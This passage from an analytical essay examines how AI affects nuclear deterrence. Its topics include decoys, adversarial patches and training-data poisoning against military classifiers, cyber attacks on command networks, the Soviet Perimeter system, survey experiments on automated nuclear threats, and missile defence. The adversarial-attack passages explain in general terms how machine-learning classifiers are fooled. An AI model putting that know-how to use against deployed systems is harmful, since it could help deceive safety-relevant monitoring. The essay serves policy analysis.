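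Radio traffic is a natural candidate for faking. A missile unit reports its position, asks for fuel and keeps to a schedule. A generative model trained on recordings of the unit's traffic could produce messages with the same timing and length, which transmitters could send from places without launchers. If the real messages are encrypted, an eavesdropper may have only these patterns to go on, and they are easier to fake than a conversation. Geist and Blumenthal add that a state could constantly mix fakes into its genuine traffic. Its opponent would then struggle to collect the clean set of real examples needed to build a detector of fakes.

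Geist and Blumenthal also consider deception that confuses an opponent without persuading it of anything in particular. They show a computer-generated picture that resembles the inside of a room at first glance but contains no recognisable object. A force might similarly use decoys, false signals and carefully arranged real equipment to produce data that neither software nor analysts could make sense of. They call an automated planner of such deception a "fog of war machine". As evidence that one could work, they cite the success of deepfakes and the known weaknesses of tracking software, but no trial against military sensors.

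A state can also start misleading an opponent's classifier years before a crisis. Geist and Lohn note that it can corrupt the opponent's training data by setting false precedents with its own behaviour. For example, if launcher crews always parked beside the same type of shed in peacetime, the opponent's software might learn to look for the shed.

### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples often fool a classifier with changes too small for people to notice. A very simple classifier shows how this can happen. It multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of plus or minus 0.01, adds the results, and labels the image a launcher if the total is above zero. If every pixel changes by 0.02 in a random direction, the total typically moves by about 0.02. If every pixel instead changes by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the total, the total falls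 by 2, a hundred times as far. Real networks are more complicated, but they can also misclassify an image when many small changes all push the result the same way.

The launchers' owner would not have a copy of the attacker's classifier but might be able to fool it anyway. Fetter and Sankaran describe experiments in which alterations designed to fool one neural network also fooled networks that other developers had built independently, and even other types of classifier, such as decision trees. This effect, called transfer, makes "black-box" attacks possible, in which someone trains a substitute classifier for the same task, designs an alteration that fools it, and uses that alteration against the target classifier. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a technologically sophisticated state might defeat software used for counterforce without fully knowing how it works.

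A missile force would face harder conditions than the experimenters did. In the black-box research that Fetter and Sankaran cite, the experimenters could see how the target classifier labelled their inputs and used those labels to adjust their substitute. An attacker would not show the missile force which of its vehicles the software had identified as launchers. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) report in *SAIPAS*, a study of radar recognition, that transfer can also weaken when the substitute and the target have learned from different data. Because much military radar data is secret, a missile force may have to train its substitute on different data from the attacker's.

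### Tests outdoors and in simulation

Altering a computer file is much easier than altering the appearance of a vehicle that cameras see from changing angles and in changing light. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested this difference on cars. They designed patterns to lower the YOLOv3 detector's estimate of how likely it is that an object is present. They printed them on paper and filmed the cars from about 40 metres up at one site and from a drone at about 60 metres at another. One pattern, roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres, lay on the roof, and another consisted of long strips on the ground around the car.

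In simulation the strips worked better, cutting the score by 86 per cent on average, against 73 per cent for the roof pattern. Outdoors the roof pattern worked better. At the 40-metre site, cars with the roof pattern kept 20 to 34 per cent of their normal score, while those with strips kept 43 per cent in one test and 75 per cent in another. The roof pattern was less reliable in the 60-metre test, where one car in direct sun kept 75 per cent of its score. Woo and Lee also trained the patterns on simulated rain, snow and fog, but this did not make them more effective.

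Woo and Lee attribute the detector's failures mainly to the optimised patterns rather than to paper covering part of the car. Their figures for the roof only partly support this. In simulation, a random pattern reduced a standard measure of detection accuracy from 56 per cent to 20 per cent, and the optimised pattern reduced it to 6 per cent. A plain sheet might therefore achieve much of the effect.

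The test favoured the deceiver in other ways. Woo and Lee had complete knowledge of an older detector, and their cameras were far closer than any satellite. At a resolution of half a metre, the roof pattern would cover about two pixels by two, too few to show its design. A launcher 20 metres long and 3 metres wide would cover about 40 pixels by 6, enough for a coarse pattern but not for fine detail.

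The evidence on radar is weaker still, although radar is the more important sensor for persistent surveillance. Lemeire and colleagues simulated attacks with corner reflectors, metal shapes that send a radar pulse back towards its source. Earlier simulations had assumed that the deceiver knew the angle from which the radar would look, and theirs did not. Four well-placed reflectors fooled one recognition network 69 per cent of the time, though the designers had full access to that network. If a disguise worked as often on the 90 launchers that the good classifier would have listed, only about 28 would remain. (This may overstate the benefit, because a vehicle with the wrong label can still end up on a target list.)

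Lemeire and colleagues found no validated test of such an attack with a real radar in flight. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, likewise criticize earlier radar attacks for neglecting physical constraints. Their own method limits the energy of the disturbance and resembles how an electronic jammer works, but they claim only "strong potential for physical realization". A physical version may not have to look natural. People find radar images hard to interpret, so the attacker is likely to depend on software, and an analyst may not notice anything odd.

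Judging by what is public, military testers know little more than academics. DARPA (2025), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told potential contractors that nobody had demonstrated attacks of this kind in operational settings. It described the resulting risks to battlefield AI as "largely unknown" and is setting up a team to attack American systems and find their weaknesses. Ordinary decoys have a much longer military record than adversarial patterns, so a cautious owner would use the patterns to supplement decoys.

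Developers can defend a classifier by training it on adversarial examples, but this mostly protects against the kinds of alteration in those examples. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2020 conference paper by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who defeated 13 proposed defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The same researchers concluded that neither attackers nor defenders could be sure of success, since every attack had failed against some defence and every defence against some attack. The advantage therefore tends to go to whoever can respond last. In a surprise strike on hidden launchers, that might be the launchers' owner, if it has hidden some of its countermeasures until the crisis.

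### Geist's case for the hider

Edward Geist, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, developed these ideas in his book *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), which argues that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, says Geist's central claim is that more sensor data will not by itself expose forces that are now safe. His two reasons concern the quality of the data and the difficulty of the computation.

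Data may be wrong by accident or because an enemy planted them. An analyst therefore needs a theory of which reports to disregard, and that theory has to come from outside the data, so collecting more reports of unknown reliability doesn't supply one. If the theory is wrong, a state planning an attack may discard the true reports and act on the false ones.

The second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how fast the work of solving a problem grows with its size. Suppose two radar images taken an hour apart each show 20 similar lorries. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair the lorries in one image with those in the other, but a computer can find the best pairing quickly without trying them all. Adding more images rules out some wrong answers but makes the calculation harder, and nobody has found an exact method for matching three or more images that is fast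 in every case.

Lin points out two limits to this argument. It applies to the worst case, and ordinary traffic may be much easier to analyse. Programs can also find approximate answers far more quickly if their designers have made sound assumptions. Geist and Blumenthal argue that an opponent could exploit those assumptions. A state that knew how a tracking program simplified the problem could arrange its vehicles so that difficult cases arose more often than they would by chance.

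The unreliability of the data seems the stronger of the two reasons. An attacker doesn't need to account for every lorry on the road, but it does need good estimates of where nearly all the launchers are. Deception would affect those estimates even if computing power were unlimited.

Geist's paper with Andrew Lohn, written five years before the book, was less favourable to the hider. It drew on three RAND workshops held in 2017 and looked ahead to 2040. The participants fell into three broad camps, which Geist and Lohn called Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists. Complacents thought that gaps in the data and the difficulty of recognising decoys would defeat even advanced AI. Alarmists expected AI to threaten existing forces, and added that a tracking system could destabilise a crisis merely because people believed it worked. Subversionists focused on an opponent's ability to trick the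 software.

At the second workshop, a group made up mainly of nuclear-security experts concluded that AI could enable states to track and target retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. Its members thought that most machine learning was inherently susceptible to manipulation, so states would be able to keep their launchers hidden. Geist's later work takes up this Subversionist argument but retains the earlier concern with perceptions.

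Geist and Lohn suggested that a tracking system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that already works, because neither side could be sure what it would achieve. They reported wide agreement that the riskiest time would be just after AI made a new capability possible, while errors and misunderstandings were still likely. Subverting AI systems could help in such a period by restoring a state's trust in its own forces, but it could also do harm if a state became convinced that it could trick an opponent's warning software and strike unnoticed.

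### More sensors, and a richer opponent

A decoy that fools a camera may not fool radar or a thermal sensor. Suppose the attacker has three independent sensors, each of which accepts 90 per cent of the launchers and rejects 20 per cent of the better decoys, and targets only objects that all three accept. Together the sensors reject 49 per cent of the decoys, but also 27 per cent of the launchers. If the attacker has 300 warheads, about 59 launchers survive, not many fewer than the 67 that survive when it uses one sensor.

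The decoys are much less effective if even one sensor can easily tell them from real launchers. If the thermal sensor alone rejected 80 per cent of the decoys, an attacker who knew to trust it could ignore the other two sensors and leave only about 10 launchers.

The owner has alternatives to building a perfect copy. Participants in the third RAND workshop suggested attacking the sensors and the communications network instead of trying to deceive the AI. DARPA wants to find out how well deception works against several sensors at once. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) told bidders that the agency's testers would have to consider effects on several sensors. The test systems include a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a drone with colour and thermal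 cameras.

A state with a large lead in AI could also overwhelm its rival's defences. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford radar satellites, underwater drones and precise missiles on a scale that its rival could not match. Pimpale uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of an additional weapon with the price of neutralising it. He says a state that has fallen behind can build more weapons, try to close or sabotage the AI lead, or seek a treaty, but he does not discuss decoys.

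Decoys also have a cost-exchange ratio. If a classifier rejects 20 per cent of them, each one adds an average of 0.8 of a target to the attacker's list. If the attacker wants to hit the whole list with weapons that cost $1 million each, a decoy is worth building for less than $800,000. If the attacker's lead in AI cuts the price of its weapons to $100,000 and raises the rejection rate to 80 per cent, that limit drops to $20,000, which might pay for a towed dummy but hardly for a vehicle that drives, heats up and transmits like a launcher. Better sensors and cheaper weapons reinforce each other, so a rich opponent with both is a more serious problem for decoys than a better classifier alone.

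Pimpale's tenfold saving is uncertain, though. He supports it with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 31 to 51 per cent of their money on making products and delivering services and the rest on research, development and administration. If AI did all the research, development and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects some of that fall, since production also involves engineers and components that are expensive to develop and test, but this is a stronger assumption than automating office work.

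The lagging state would also keep some advantages. Geist and Blumenthal stress that it can model its own forces from complete records, while the attacker has only noisy and possibly false observations. The lagging state might get help from a more advanced partner. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that Russia or China could help North Korea or Iran defeat American recognition software.

How long such advantages would last depends on how large a lead one expects. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think the prospect of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, could create windows of opportunity for a disarming strike. Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside because it would change far more than the nuclear balance, so their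 arguments about deception concern AI that is powerful but still fallible.

### What each side can test

According to Lin, the hider's main advantage is testing. The hider knows its own launchers and countermeasures, so it can try one against the other in a simulator. The attacker knows them less well and has to plan without knowing how the hider will respond.

Countermeasures that the owner has held back for war put the attacker at its greatest disadvantage. Suppose the attacker's classifier has rejected 80 per cent of the decoys it has seen in peacetime, which suggests that 10 launchers would survive. If there is a one-in-four chance that the owner has stored better decoys that would let 67 survive, the expected number of survivors rises to 24. The owner gains this protection even if it has no better decoys, provided that the attacker thinks it might.

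Unfamiliar targets can defeat software, as happened by accident in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi missiles broke up as they descended, and the debris confused the American Patriot missile-defence system, whose designers had expected a more advanced missile that would stay in one piece. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the system needed eleven software modifications before it worked against the Iraqi missiles. Engineers had time to make these changes during the war, but they would not have time during a nuclear first strike.

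Owners cannot fully test their decoys, because a simulator can only show how a decoy performs against sensors the owner knows about. An attacker that had learned to recognise the decoys would have good reason to keep quiet, so the owner might rely on them for years after they had stopped working. Holding countermeasures back for war is also risky, because crews get little practice with them and deploying them during a crisis may look like preparation for an attack.

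### Actual and believed concealment

Deterrence depends on how many launchers the attacker thinks would survive, but the damage from retaliation depends on how many actually survive. The owner's estimate affects how quickly the owner disperses its launchers or fires them. The table combines the 67 and 10 survivors from the decoy contest in different ways. If each launcher carries one warhead, and failed communications and missile defences stop the same proportion as in the earlier examples, 67 survivors deliver about 54 warheads and 10 deliver about eight.

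| Actual survivors | Attacker expects | Owner expects | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 67 | 67 | Strong deterrence, and no pressure to fire early |
| 67 | 10 | 67 | The attacker may strike, expecting eight warheads in return and receiving 54 |
| 67 | 67 | 10 | The owner may disperse or fire early although its force is safe |
| 10 | 67 | 67 | The force is exposed, but deterrence holds while nobody knows |
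| 10 | 10 | 67 | The attacker may strike, and the owner has taken no precautions |

Secret concealment is most likely to produce the second row. It saves the launchers but doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker doesn't know about it. An owner can partly avoid this by announcing that it has decoys while keeping their design and location secret. An attacker that knows there are 900 decoys, but not which vehicles they are, has good reason to doubt its target list.

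Announcing that it has decoys may not convince a state's rivals, since a state with no working decoys could make the same claim. Geist and Blumenthal expect widespread deception to make governments more nervous even if it protects weapons, because each would know that it could not see what its rivals were hiding. Trust would also be harder to build, as neither side could rule out that the other had staged whatever it agreed to show. An opponent that counts 1,000 apparent launchers may also prepare for 1,000 missiles, so decoys that improve first-strike stability could contribute to an arms race.

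The third row helps to explain why an owner's confidence matters even when its weapons are safe. Horowitz (2026) expects that states confident in their second-strike forces will be less likely to adopt AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. Decoys that the owner has tested and trusts might therefore make it less tempted to automate, whether or not they fool the attacker.

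The two sides' beliefs can also diverge in limited wars. Geist and Lohn argue that a state can use a counterforce capability to extract concessions without using it in an attack, as long as its opponent fears that the capability exists. Good concealment makes the launchers' owner harder to intimidate. But if the attacker wrongly thinks it could destroy 90 of the 100 launchers, it will underestimate the nuclear damage it risks in a limited attack. It may also take the owner's calm as a sign that escalation is unlikely. Both mistakes make the attack look more worthwhile than it is.

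## Cutting off or intercepting retaliation, and automated ways to preserve it

A launcher that survives a first strike adds to the retaliation only if its crew receives an order to fire (the term c in the retaliation formula) and its warhead gets past the enemy's missile defences (the term d). In the first example, where 30 of 100 warheads survive, an attacker could halve the retaliation by cutting c from 0.9 to 0.45, without finding another launcher. The state that owns the launchers can respond with extra communication links, retaliation that does not wait for an order, or weapons that go round the defences. Some of these responses reduce human control over the weapons.

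### Blocking or delaying the launch order

Besides launch orders, nuclear command and control has to carry out decisions to terminate nuclear use and to disable weapons, according to Shanahan in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. An attacker who cuts an opponent's communication links may therefore leave the opponent unable to order an attack or to call one off.

A physical attack can use missiles to hit command bunkers and relay stations, and anti-satellite weapons to destroy the satellites that detect launches or relay messages. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that China tested an anti-satellite weapon in 2007 and India in 2019. Some warning satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on them meant to weaken conventional forces could also deprive nuclear commanders of warning. Pimpale writes that a submarine-launched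 missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which leaves leaders very little time to issue an order before the first warheads land.

A cyber attack could disable equipment, corrupt messages, or make operators doubt genuine messages. Even a temporary disruption can weaken retaliation. Suppose 30 launchers have survived, and the attacker finds and destroys 10 per cent of the remaining ones every hour. If the order arrives six hours late, only 16 launchers are left to receive it, so the delay has lowered s even though every surviving crew eventually gets the message.

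Much of the concern about AI's role in cutting off retaliation is that it could find software flaws faster than people do. Pimpale's example from 2026 is Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that demonstrated automated discovery of vulnerabilities. He thinks an attacker is unlikely to be able to hack a warning system outright, but suggests that such flaws could help the attacker confuse or delay the system, or make its owner trust it less.

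Such a demonstration does not show that a model could get into a nuclear network. To find a flaw, the model needs a copy of the software or a connection to a machine that runs it, and its testers can supply either. Nuclear command networks may use unusual software on equipment with no internet connection, and their owners keep the details secret. An attacker would need to learn what the network consists of and find a way in before the model's ability to find flaws became useful.

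Isolating a system from the internet does not fully protect it, though. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) gives the example of Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyber attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, which succeeded even though the plant was isolated. The United States has also acknowledged using cyber capabilities during its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. None of these targets was the command system of a nuclear power, and an attacker who fails against a centrifuge plant can try again without risking nuclear retaliation.

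Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed these obstacles in a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy expects command networks to be among a state's best-protected networks, and AI to help defenders as well as attackers. An attacker would probably need access to the network long before the strike, and if the intrusion were discovered, it could provoke the escalation the attacker wanted to avoid. The attacker also could not test its malware on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a war. It could use a simulation instead, but the accuracy of that simulation would depend on how much it knew about a secret system.

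Even an untested flaw can affect decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many teams that could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. Players in a game risk nothing, so these percentages are a poor guide to what governments would do, but they suggest that some people would see a cyber advantage as a chance to strike first.

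### How much redundancy helps

Countries usually protect their ability to order retaliation by having many ways to send the same order. Lalwani says the American system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including infrared satellites, radars, and fixed and mobile command centres. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Airborne command posts are hard to track because the Earth's curvature limits radar range.

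If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of cutting any one link, and the links fail independently, a force with a single link receives its order half the time. With five links, it receives the order about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). But if all five use the same software, and the attacker has a 20 per cent chance of disabling it everywhere at once, the chance that the order arrives falls to about 78 per cent (0.8 × 0.97), and adding more links cannot raise it above 80 per cent.

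Shooting down ten satellites hardly damages a constellation of several thousand, but it would have disabled an older one of twelve. Satellites of one design may still share software and ground stations, so a large constellation protects better against missiles than against hacking. Using different kinds of equipment on different frequencies guards against both, but makes the system harder to maintain.

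A state can also issue the order before the war. British missile submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the captain concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, he or she opens the letter, which may contain an instruction to retaliate. An attack on communications cannot remove that instruction. But the captain has to judge from inside a submarine whether Britain has been destroyed, and a long communications failure might look much the same.

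### The Soviet Perimeter system

A decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill the leaders or cut them off before they can order retaliation. The Soviet Union's answer was Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it worked roughly as follows:

1. Someone switched the system on.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion.
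3. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it still had a working link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead too and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.
5. The official could then order retaliation.

Accounts differ on how automatic the last step was. Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter semi-autonomous because a person in the bunker still had to act. Winter-Levy says it was meant to retaliate automatically once it determined that the national command had been destroyed. If a person had to act, a false sensor reading would have put a frightened officer in charge of the arsenal, which is dangerous, but the officer could have doubted the reading. The same error could have started a nuclear war if the system was fully automatic.

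Either way, Perimeter waited for explosions on Soviet soil, so it was less exposed to false alarms than launch on warning, which relies on satellites and radars to detect missiles in flight. It may have reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders to act on a doubtful warning, since they could expect retaliation even if the attack was real and killed them. Perimeter could raise c, but the benefit depended on weapons surviving the attack.

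### The proposal for an American equivalent

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online journal War on the Rocks that the United States might need an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They worried that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could shorten the interval between detecting an attack and losing the ability to retaliate, perhaps leaving a president too little time to assess the warning, consult advisers and send an order.

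The case for such a system is stronger for some weapons than for others. Silo-based missiles must launch before the enemy's warheads land, so an automatic system could save them only by firing on warning, before any explosion confirmed the attack. Submarines at sea can wait for an order to get through, and a surviving command aircraft or a sealed letter can provide one without a computer making the decision. Since the United States keeps a large part of its force at sea, faster attacks are more likely to delay its retaliation than to prevent it.

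In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) find very few scholars in favour of automating nuclear use, and even relative optimists about AI in nuclear command want a person to make the decision. The owner of a rule-based system like Perimeter can at least read its rules. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a machine-learning system might leave its operators unsure why it had indicated that an attack was under way. It would also give hackers a new target, because someone who deceived the system could start a war between two other states.

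### Do automated threats work better?

Perimeter was defensive, but a state could also automate its launch decision to support an act of aggression. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a small piece of territory can normally still back down. If a computer will fire automatically, the leader has given up that option, like a driver in the game of Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

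Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the second, which respondents read afterward, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO did so. Some read that Putin would give the order himself, and others that an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the intervention. In both cases, British and American intelligence had confirmed the arrangement.

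To stress the difference, the first study told respondents that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second study left this sentence out. The third used the second study's wording with members of parliament, who read both nuclear threats in random order because there were too few to divide into groups. The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control.

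| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Perceived chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (0.6 points) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (1.6 points) |

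Making the threat explicit had clearer effects than automating it. In the first study, 35 per cent of respondents thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Among the politicians, the estimated chance of nuclear use rose only from about 34 to 39 per cent.

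The politicians' answers are the most relevant and the oddest. Automation did not make them think nuclear use more likely, yet it made them less willing to defy Russia. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, because nobody can bargain with it. Or the politicians may have thought they could more easily justify a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. The sample is small, and the shift in support was only 0.18 on a seven-point scale. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes "meaningful but modest".

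A rough calculation shows how much more the threatening state would need. Suppose Estonia is worth 20 to Russia, in the arbitrary units used earlier, and a nuclear exchange would cost it 1,000. If y is the chance that the automatic system fires for any reason, the threat pays only if

**(1 − y) × 20 > y × 1,000**

which requires y to be below about 2 per cent. NATO would have to be almost certain to give way, and the system almost certain not to malfunction, during the whole crisis. Even if the exchange stayed small and cost only 200, y would have to stay below about 9 per cent. In the first study, 45 per cent of the public still favoured defiance after an explicit nuclear threat. Public opinion is not the same as the probability that a government will act, but nothing in the surveys suggests near-certain surrender.

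The same calculation gives the threatening state a reason to bluff. A leader who announces an automatic system but secretly keeps control gets some of the credibility without the risk. Rivals know this, and they could not easily check the claim, because no government would hand over the source code of its launch system. The experiments avoided this problem by having intelligence agencies vouch for the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz think that a real-world claim would be more believable from a leader who was losing a war or distrusted his own officers. They also think that a claim might influence rivals who only half believed it.

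In terms of the stability–instability paradox, an automated threat fits the brinkmanship model. It is meant to raise q, the chance that a limited attack succeeds, by making escalation harder to stop. Fear of an accident adds to the pressure on the target, so the public's fear of malfunction could help the coercer. The politicians did not share that fear to a significant degree. If governments resemble the politicians, the owner of an automated system would bear the full risk of an accident but gain little extra leverage from the fear of one.

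### Sorting warheads from decoys

Retaliatory missiles that launch still have to get through the attacker's defences. A land-based missile travels between the United States and Russia or China in less than 30 minutes, at about 20 times the speed of sound. To intercept it, the attacker has to detect the launch, predict the missile's path and steer an interceptor into the warhead. Software already helps with prediction, and machine learning could help with the harder problem of deciding what to hit.

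A warhead spends most of its flight in space, where no air slows lighter objects, so a balloon released beside it follows the same path. A classifier might separate them by combining several measurements over time, such as how each object tumbles, how quickly it cools and how its radar echo changes. As with launchers on land, developers need examples of what they are looking for. Winter-Levy expects opponents to hide their decoys, and says they could also manipulate their missile tests so that observers train software on misleading data.

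The table shows how much a better classifier would help the defender. In each case the defender has 60 interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of destroying the object it is aimed at. The 27 warheads are those left to retaliate in the earlier example, and each travels with nine decoys unless the table lists a different number. The classifier keeps 90 per cent of the warheads on its target list.

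| Case | Objects on the list | Warheads destroyed | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 warheads, no decoys | 27 | 25 | 2 |
| 27 warheads, no classifier | 270 | 4 | 23 |
| 27 warheads, classifier rejects 80% of decoys | 73 | 14 | 13 |
| 27 warheads, classifier rejects 95% of decoys | 36 | 20 | 7 |
| 90 warheads, classifier rejects 80% of decoys | 243 | 14 | 76 |

The quality of both the classifier and the decoys matters a great deal in the middle rows. If the owner improved its decoys until the classifier rejected only 20 per cent of them, 22 warheads would arrive, almost as many as with no classifier.

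The last row represents an opponent that fires its whole force first. The defence destroys the same 14 warheads, but 76 get through. Missile defence is therefore much more useful to a state that has already struck than to one that waits to be attacked. Without defences, the state in this example would limit its damage by striking first if it put the chance of being attacked above 30 per cent (27/90). With 60 interceptors and the 80 per cent classifier, that threshold falls to about 17 per cent (13/76). A fixed stock of interceptors stops a larger share of a small attack than of a large one, which reduces first-strike stability. The earlier calculation, in which the threshold depended only on s, assumed that the share was the same for both.

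### What Golden Dome had achieved by late 2026

The main test of these ideas is Golden Dome, the missile shield over the United States that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. Its best-known component would put interceptors in orbit, where they could attack a missile while its engines are still burning. The missile is then large, hot and slow, and has not yet released any decoys, so the defender does not have to tell them from warheads.

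In the programme's first milestone test, in June 2026, a directed-energy system autonomously detected, targeted and destroyed drones and cruise missiles, not intercontinental missiles, according to OKDiario's *The U.S. just ran the first test of its Golden Dome shield*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called it a "full mission success", but the Pentagon did not immediately disclose the location, the type of weapon or the number of targets. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported in August that the first large-scale tests concentrated on command software and the links between sensors and weapons.

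Work on Golden Dome's orbital interceptors was at an early stage. By August, companies had finished a first round of trials in which they passed sensor data to an interceptor and ran its engines, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США провели первые успешные испытания технологий для «Золотого купола»*. The US Space Force has awarded 12 companies $3.2 billion for prototypes. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* reports plans for flight tests from 2027, a final test against a missile in flight in 2029 and procurement from 2030. Trump had promised a fully operational shield before his term ends in 2029. Money has not been the immediate obstacle, as the programme had already committed 90 per cent of its funding by August, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026).

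The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, put its long-term cost at no more than $185 billion. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office said it lacked the details to estimate the cost of the actual design, but that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. That system would have 7,800 satellites in low orbit, each lasting about five years, so the United States would have to launch some 30,000 over the 20 years. The shield could repel an attack by a regional power such as North Korea, but a Russian or Chinese attack might overwhelm it, according to the Romanian news site Gândul's *Pentagonul a finalizat cu succes primul test al sistemului „Golden Dome*.

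Stopping even a few missiles takes many satellites because a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, and few satellites are within range during that time. Each satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and spends most of that time too far away. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on advanced AI and deterrence, estimates that it would take more than 1,600 orbital interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18. If each of the 7,800 satellites carried one interceptor of similar performance, the constellation could destroy about five such missiles launched together from the same area.

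This ratio weakens Pimpale's argument that cheap AI-assisted engineering could make missile defence affordable. He imagines interceptors at $100,000 each against missiles at $1 million. If it takes 1,600 interceptors to cover one more missile, the defender pays $160 million for them, or $640 million over 20 years if it has to replace them every five. The defender would do better against missiles launched from many places, because different satellites would be in range of each. This would help after a first strike, when the surviving missiles may be scattered. But the missiles' owner knows where the satellites are and can launch when fewer are in range.

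### Poseidon and uncrewed bombers

Russia's nuclear-armed torpedo Poseidon would also keep d high, because it would travel underwater and avoid missile defences entirely. It is about 20 metres long and two metres wide, and it could wait at sea for a signal to attack.

Doubts about whether Poseidon exists have faded as the programme has become more visible, though most claims about its performance remain unverified. Russia first tested a prototype in November 2016, from the submarine Sarov, according to *Nosič jaderného Armageddonu* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. President Putin announced a successful test in October 2025. A year later tests were still under way, and Russian experts expected the first vehicles to go on duty by 2030, according to *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which cited the Russian newspaper Izvestia.

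*Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that the Khabarovsk, the submarine meant to carry Poseidon, was undergoing sea trials in the White Sea in August 2026. El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* reports that the submarine can carry up to six Poseidons and that the navy had not yet accepted it into service. None of these tests shows that Poseidon could cross an ocean, stay hidden for months or find a harbour at the end.

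Published figures for the vehicle vary widely. The Izvestia report gives a top speed of 60 to 70 knots (110 to 130 kilometres an hour), while El Cronista gives up to 100 knots and a range of 10,000 kilometres. Estimates of the warhead's yield run from 2 to 100 megatons, and experts dispute whether it could cause the "radioactive tsunami" described in Russian publicity. The vehicle would take about three and a half days to travel 10,000 kilometres at 120 kilometres an hour, and it would make a lot of noise. It would be quieter at 10 kilometres an hour, but the journey would take six weeks.

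A weapon this slow is useless for a surprise attack on an opponent's missiles, so it does not add to the fear of a first strike the way a faster missile would. It is better suited to retaliation. William Alberque, a former NATO arms-control official, sees it as both a second-strike weapon and a means of psychological pressure, according to a Telegraph report relayed in Gazzetta.gr's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*. How easily NATO could detect it is unknown.

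The long journey makes loss of control more serious, because two governments might agree to a ceasefire on the second day while the torpedo was still on its way and out of radio contact. Its designers also have to decide what it does if it receives no signal. If it is programmed to wait, an attacker can neutralise it by destroying the transmitter, but programming it to attack means that a broken antenna could lead it to destroy a city. A crewed submarine can also lose contact, but its officers can look for other evidence before they act.

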